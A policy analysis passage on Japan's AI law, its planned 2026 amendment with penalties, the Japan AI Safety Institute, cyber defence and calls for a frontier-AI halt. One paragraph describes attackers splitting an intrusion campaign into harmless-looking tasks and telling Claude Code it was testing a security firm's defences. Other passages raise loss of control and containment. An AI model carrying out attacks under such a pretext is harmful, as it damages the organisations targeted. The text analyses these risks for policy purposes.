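OpenAI did change course on characters. On 3 October, Sam Altman promised rights holders more control, closer to a system of prior permission. The Act probably had little to do with this, because he made the promise about a week before Kiuchi described the government's request to reporters, and American studios were also unhappy. The promise concerned what users could generate, not the training that CODA objected to and that Article 30-4 largely allows.

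The episode is only a mild test because OpenAI wants customers in Japan and had reasons outside Japan to avoid a fight with rights holders, so it was already somewhat inclined to do what ministers asked. If the company had refused, the government could have investigated and offered advice under Article 16. After that, it would have had to rely on bad publicity or lawsuits by rights holders.

### The return of penalties

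By May 2026 the party wanted a stronger law. Its white paper that month called for "designing trust", meaning a mix of regulation, technical controls and public literacy, instead of debating "more or less regulation". It described the passing of the Act as "a starting point, not a destination" and asked the government to examine penalties for operators that act in bad faith. The regulatory news service MLex reported that the party was proposing "stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation". In July the cabinet promised to keep the Act under active and constant review.

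A government working group on the legal framework first met on 28 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) lists its members and reports the discussion. Akihisa Shiozaki, formerly the project team's organiser and now state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the members that a one-dimensional debate about tightening or loosening regulation was no longer adequate. This was close to the party's position in May. Three of the seven members, Okada, Ikegai and Tonomura, had helped to write the 2024 draft.

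Some members found Article 16 too weak. It is written for cases where AI has already infringed someone's rights, so officials may not be able to demand reports when harm is only likely. Others worried that regulation would go too far. Firms that couldn't tell whether the law covered them might avoid AI altogether, and if Japan couldn't enforce its rules abroad, the burden would fall on domestic firms.

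Six developers gave their views on 11 November. Anthropic called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported oversight limited to the developers of the most advanced models. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a model's release, and to limit any incident reporting to cases such as serious harm that had actually occurred in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted rules that would be as effective for foreign services as for domestic ones.

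A week later, officials circulated a draft outline acknowledging that some firms had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞. Officials didn't name the firms or the inquiries. The study group had said in 2024 that binding rules were for cases where the state couldn't expect voluntary action, and now the government had such cases. It wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to talk, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of a Kyodo News report. This aim is very close to the party's concern with bad faith.

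On 27 November the government's AI panel set out the contents of an amendment bill. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which summarizes Kyodo's reporting, adds that providers would have to make their systems refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prevent those systems from breaking into other companies' servers on their own. The rules would apply to firms with a certain number of users in Japan. People who only use AI would not face penalties.

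If a provider's safeguards were inadequate, the government would first recommend improvements, then order them, and punish the firm only if it defied the order. In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, Faisal (2026) reports maximum penalties of a ¥100 million fine (about $628,000) and, for individuals, one year in prison. He also writes that officials could inspect premises, publicly name firms that don't comply, and penalise false reports. Jiji and IT之家 report no amounts, so the figures need confirmation.

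| | Draft Basic Law (February 2024) | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Amendment outline (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Designated developers of large foundation models | Firms that use AI in their business | Providers of advanced AI services with enough users in Japan |
| Duties | Seven, including testing, security and disclosure | Cooperation with government policy | Safeguards against misuse and unexpected behaviour |
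| Reporting | Regular reports on compliance | None required | Reports of serious incidents, and answers to official requests |
| State powers | Designation, inspection, requests for correction | Investigation, guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders; inspections, according to Faisal |
| Penalties | Fines and criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None | For defying orders or reporting duties |
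| Foreign firms | Geographical scope undecided | Guidance and advice only | Covered if people in Japan use the service enough |

The amendment would restore much of what the 2024 draft contained. That draft was mostly meant to make developers govern themselves responsibly and report to the state how they did so. The 2026 plan focuses more on particular dangers, chiefly cyberattacks and weapons, and its outline of 18 November calls regulation of AI development as such inappropriate. Its penalties are "indirect", meaning that a firm with poor safeguards commits no punishable offence until it disobeys a government order. The 2024 draft left this point unclear. The arrangement gives firms a chance to correct honest mistakes, but a reckless provider could wait for the first order before spending anything on safety.

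Regulating service providers instead of developers could also leave a gap. A developer can publish a model's weights, the values it learned in training, for anyone to download and run. If that developer offers no service in Japan, the new law may not cover it, whereas the 2024 draft could have covered it by designation. Members of the working group raised the problem of such models at their first meeting, especially those whose developer is unknown.

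The main targets are foreign providers, which are also the hardest to punish. Jiji's reporter took the duty to prevent cyberattacks to be aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Faisal adds Google and China's DeepSeek. If Faisal's figure for the fine is right, it is lower than California's maximum of $1 million and far below the EU's ceiling for general-purpose models of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company of OpenAI's size could easily pay it. A public order to fix an unsafe product would do more damage, at least to a company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries, though DeepSeek may have less to lose.

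Taira's influence on the amendment is plausible but indirect. Six months before the outline appeared, his subcommittee asked for penalties to be examined, and his former colleague Shiozaki now speaks for the Cabinet Office on the subject. The press accounts of the outline don't mention Taira. According to Faisal, the government plans to submit the bill to parliament's ordinary session in 2027. It still has to decide how capable a model must be, and how many people in Japan must use it, before the duties apply.

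## What the state should do about dangerous AI

Under the planned amendment, officials could order a provider to improve inadequate safeguards, so the government needs people who can assess them. Taira and his team have argued since late 2023 that Japan needs its own experts for this. Their main remedy for dangerous AI is to make the state more capable, with an institute to test models and a cybersecurity office to respond to attacks.

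### From expert warnings to autonomous attacks

On 7 March 2024 Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal spoke to the Liberal Democratic Party's project team about government policy for advanced AI. Bengio helped to found modern AI research and is among the best-known scientists to warn that it could end in catastrophe. The team's white paper, which followed five weeks later, noted that experts around the world were already warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their concern was that people might lose control of such systems, with destructive results.

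The team wrote one sentence about this danger, after a long list of other risks that included factual errors, fraud, unemployment and addiction to AI. It then said that concern about risks must not deter people from using or developing AI. The proposals that came closest to addressing the danger were the minimal law for extremely risky models and research on making AI itself safer. Bengio's visit may have prompted the warning, but it had little visible effect on the programme.

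By 2026 Taira's subcommittee saw more concrete dangers, and expected malfunctioning AI agents to threaten people's lives and property, and even national security. It worried most about cyberattacks and cited two announcements by Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported that attackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, had used its programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the AI that it was testing defences for a security firm. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people made decisions at only four to six points in each operation, according to 日本時事新聞.

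The other announcement came in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model could independently find large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities in major software, and the company withheld it from general release. The Liberal Democratic Party paper concluded that stronger AI-driven cyber defence was "no longer an option but a precondition" for an AI-driven nation.

Taira was blunter in a three-part interview with the business magazine Toyo Keizai in November 2026. He said "saturation attacks" by AI had already begun, in which the AI makes its own decisions and keeps attacking after a first instruction. He recalled telling parliament as a minister that a world of "AI against AI" would come, and thought AI progress was now accelerating.

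These dangers come mostly from people who use AI as a weapon. Loss of control is a different problem, because stronger defences against hackers may not help if a developer can't control its own system. The 2026 paper comes closest to addressing loss of control when it proposes international talks on "containment measures" for threatening models. While preparing the paper, the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but its list of hearings includes no independent critic like Bengio.

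### Japan AISI and the British model

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the first international AI safety summit. The project team made an urgent proposal the following month, Kishida announced a Japanese institute, and Japan AISI opened on 14 February 2024. The 2024 white paper credits the proposal with the institute's creation. The proposal may have sped up the decision, but Japan already had a strong reason to follow its allies.

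The government put the institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The founding plan, 内閣府 (2024), gave it five small teams, for planning, technology, evaluation frameworks, standards and security. The institute has since published guides on how to evaluate AI and on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses. It has also led joint tests in an international network of such institutes.

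In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, slides dated 7 April 2026, 内閣府 officials wrote that Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had been unable to build its own testing tools or carry out evaluations. It relied on work by national laboratories that it didn't direct, and had begun to hire companies such as NEC. It didn't check models for backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker), deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. The officials blamed a lack of staff and money. In effect, when Anthropic revealed Mythos that month, Japan had no public institute equipped to examine such a model.

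As a remedy, Taira's subcommittee had proposed on 19 December 2025 that developers around the world should come to ask Japan AISI to test their most advanced models before release. Its benchmark was the British institute, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* tasks with "carefully examining, evaluating, and testing new types of AI". To prepare Japan AISI for this role, the party asked for 60 staff instead of 30, secondments from every ministry, salaries above civil service rates, and stable funding. Officials compared the two institutes as follows.

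| | Japan AISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with posts elsewhere | More than 200, of whom 90 are specialists |
| Target | 60 in the 2026 fiscal year, 100 by 2028 | 300 |
| Money | ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget; ¥8.8 billion in 2025 for strengthening the institute | Initial budget of £100 million (about ¥20 billion) |
| Access | Cooperation agreement with Anthropic | Privileged access to leading models and priority access to computing power |

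On the day of the party's proposal, Takaichi ordered ministers to aim for a staff of 200, "on a par with Britain". The proposal made the same comparison, which suggests that the party and her office had coordinated. But the funding predated the proposal, since it asked ministries to make good use of the supplementary budget. The party's influence is clearer on secondments. From February 2026 the Cabinet Office asked ministries to send staff for a total of 13 posts, citing both the prime minister's order and the party's proposal.

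The roadmap reaches only half of Takaichi's number by the 2028 fiscal year. It also departs somewhat from the British model. Officials want Japan AISI to be able to run its own tests, but with benchmarks that government and industry build together. This would save money and bring in knowledge from factories and hospitals. It would also give companies a say in the tests their products have to pass.

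In a sign of progress, the institute had by October 2026 tested how well several models could develop attack code. 日本時事新聞 reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 on a 16-point scale, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, averaged 2.80. The institute called the ability of models with published weights "limited". The results are useful, but anyone could already download those models, so this wasn't the testing before release that the party wants.

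### Cyber defence and a headquarters for emergencies

Taira had more direct power over cybersecurity than over AI. He was Japan's first cybersecurity minister, and parliament passed the active cyber defence law during his term, in May 2025. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. It lets the government analyse technical data from communications that cross Japan's borders, and lets the police and the armed forces access and disable servers used in an attack. The main parts of the law took effect in October 2026. In July 2025 the government also turned its cybersecurity centre into a stronger National Cybersecurity Office.

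In the monthly *Chihei* (2025), Osamu Aoki and Gyo Ishii argued that the law would give the police more power and endanger the secrecy of communications, which Japan's constitution protects. Taira replies that the government doesn't look at the content of messages. This answers part of the objection, but technical data can still reveal who is in contact with whom.

Other politicians think the law is too weak. On 27 October 2026 Yuichiro Tamaki, leader of the opposition Democratic Party for the People, warned that the system might already be obsolete, according to 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026). He argued that attackers have an advantage over defenders because they use AI without restrictions. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer who leads the party Team Mirai, told Toyo Keizai that Japan gives ethical hackers too little room to work and should reconsider what public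 bodies pay specialists.

The white paper of May 2026 proposed measures that could begin before the law was in place. In response to Mythos and the earlier attack, the party asked the National Cybersecurity Office to start checking the systems of ministries and infrastructure operators at once. The financial regulator would organise exercises against AI-driven attacks and help banks use AI to find their own weaknesses. Officials would also study the safety reports that developers publish about new models. These precautions are sensible, but the last depends on what developers choose to publish.

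Cyberattacks on Japanese companies and local governments grew more serious from late September. 蔵前 and 伊藤 (2026), in *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く(中)】｢約80億円要求｣GMOへの攻撃…国にできることは､経営者の責任は*, asked Taira about one of the worst, in which intruders broke into a cloud service of GMO Internet Group, manipulated customers' currency-trading accounts and demanded about ¥8 billion. GMO asked the government to use active cyber defence. Taira replied that those powers are basically for national security, not ordinary crime, though he acknowledged that the line is blurring. For example, he said, an attack like the 2023 ransomware attack that stopped container handling at Nagoya port for about three days would be a security matter if a state was behind it.

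Finding out who is behind an attack may take time, and AI shortens the time available, which creates a legal problem. Taira advised companies to go to the police first and then share details of the attack with the National Cybersecurity Office.

He also wants a cyber response headquarters in the prime minister's office. In the third part of the interview with 蔵前 and 伊藤, he compared it to the headquarters that governments set up for Covid-19 and major earthquakes. Constituents had told him they were frightened, and some had asked whether their bank deposits were safe. A headquarters under the prime minister could settle disputes between ministries quickly and reassure the public. But Japan created the National Cybersecurity Office only in 2025 to coordinate policy, and a second body could confuse the chain of command unless the government specifies which is in charge.

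### DeepSeek, deepfakes and elections

Taira's advice on DeepSeek was based on a narrower concern, data protection. In early 2025, as Digital Minister, he urged public officials to avoid its chatbot, or at least to be careful with it, until that concern had been resolved. Japan's privacy regulator warned that the company stored users' data in China, where Chinese law applied. The concern would largely disappear if a Japanese organisation ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers, because the data wouldn't be sent to DeepSeek. The weights could still contain a hidden backdoor, and Japan AISI wasn't checking for those.

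The party has relied more on companies to deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI. Many countries held elections in 2024, and that year's white paper warned that false information could damage the foundation of democracy. In February 2024, 20 global technology companies had agreed in Munich to work against deceptive AI content in elections, and the white paper asked firms to do the same in Japan. It also called for faster removal of illegal material, including videos that impersonate people, and better tools for detecting AI-generated content.

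The party was cautious about false information that isn't illegal, and asked the government for broader measures by the summer, "with careful consideration". This caution is understandable, since a ruling party that decides what is false during an election has a conflict of interest. But a voluntary promise does little about a platform that refuses to join or someone who makes a fake with a freely available model.

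### The Hiroshima AI Process as a framework for dangerous models

The white papers present the Hiroshima AI Process as proof of Japanese leadership and a reason for soft law. Through the process, G7 governments agreed in 2023 on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but left each country to decide whether to enforce them by law. The 2024 paper cited that freedom to defend Japan's choice of guidelines.

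Developers can now answer a standard questionnaire on how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes their practices easier to compare, though the answers are self-reported. By March 2026, 25 organisations had taken part, nine of them Japanese companies, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). A "Friends Group" of countries and regions had 56 members by the Cabinet Office's count, about 49 of them from outside the G7.

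The 2026 paper gives the G7 process a much harder task. It asks the communications ministry to lead talks on when governments should audit particularly powerful models and how to contain them if they become a threat. This is the party's most direct but least developed proposal on extreme risk. It doesn't define a powerful model or say who could order its containment. China, one of the two leading developers of AI, is also not a member of the G7. The talks could start from a voluntary code, but containment would need governments that can make developers comply.

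### The demand for a halt

The Japanese Communist Party wants to prevent such models from being built. On 1 October 2026 its members of parliament asked the government to press the United States, China and other leading countries to suspend or ban the development of frontier AI. They also want Japan to start talks, through the United Nations and elsewhere, on a treaty that would require safety checks, human control and international monitoring.

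They start from loss of control, warning that AI that no longer follows human instructions could attack infrastructure and banks, and that military AI could start a war that turns nuclear. They cite early reports of AI carrying out cyberattacks that nobody intended, and warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. They conclude that Japan has to change what other countries do, because it can't avoid these dangers alone. At home, they want the state to supervise developers, large users and major investors, and to cancel plans to use AI in military command systems.

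Tetsuro Fukunaga, the Cabinet Office official who received the demand, agreed that the risk from advanced AI had risen since the cabinet adopted its AI plan in July, according to *Shimbun Akahata*. He also told the delegation that the government was considering a review of the AI Promotion Act.

Taira's approach depends on good relations with the developers that the Communists want to stop. According to the headline of his third Toyo Keizai interview, the government can now work closely with American frontier AI companies if something happens. Other members of his party called for closer ties between Anthropic, the National Cybersecurity Office and Japan AISI on 13 October 2026, when the party's new AI and digital headquarters, led by Takuya Hirai, heard from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

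The case for this approach is that Japan needs help now. American developers are the first to know what their models can do, and they often see how attackers misuse them. Japan can't stop American or Chinese research, and even a successful halt would leave existing models in attackers' hands. The Communists' demand also leaves out what Japan would offer or threaten in order to persuade either country.

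But a company that shares information voluntarily can stop, and some firms had already failed to cooperate with the government's inquiries under the AI Promotion Act. Close ties with a developer also make it harder to judge that developer independently. The Communists want a regulator independent of both government and industry. Japan AISI is independent of neither, and its draft purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. That is a strange aim for a safety institute, and the Communists have the better argument on this point.

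Their call for a halt is harder to assess. It would look stronger if AI systems caused serious harm against the wishes of both their users and their developers, and if safeguards repeatedly failed to stop them. It would also need some sign that the United States and China might agree to a halt and could verify each other's compliance. Taira's approach would gain support if a developer's warning let Japanese banks or power companies fix a weakness before an attack, or if a Japan AISI test led a developer to change or delay a model. So far Japan has agreements, meetings and a first set of test results, but no published case of either.
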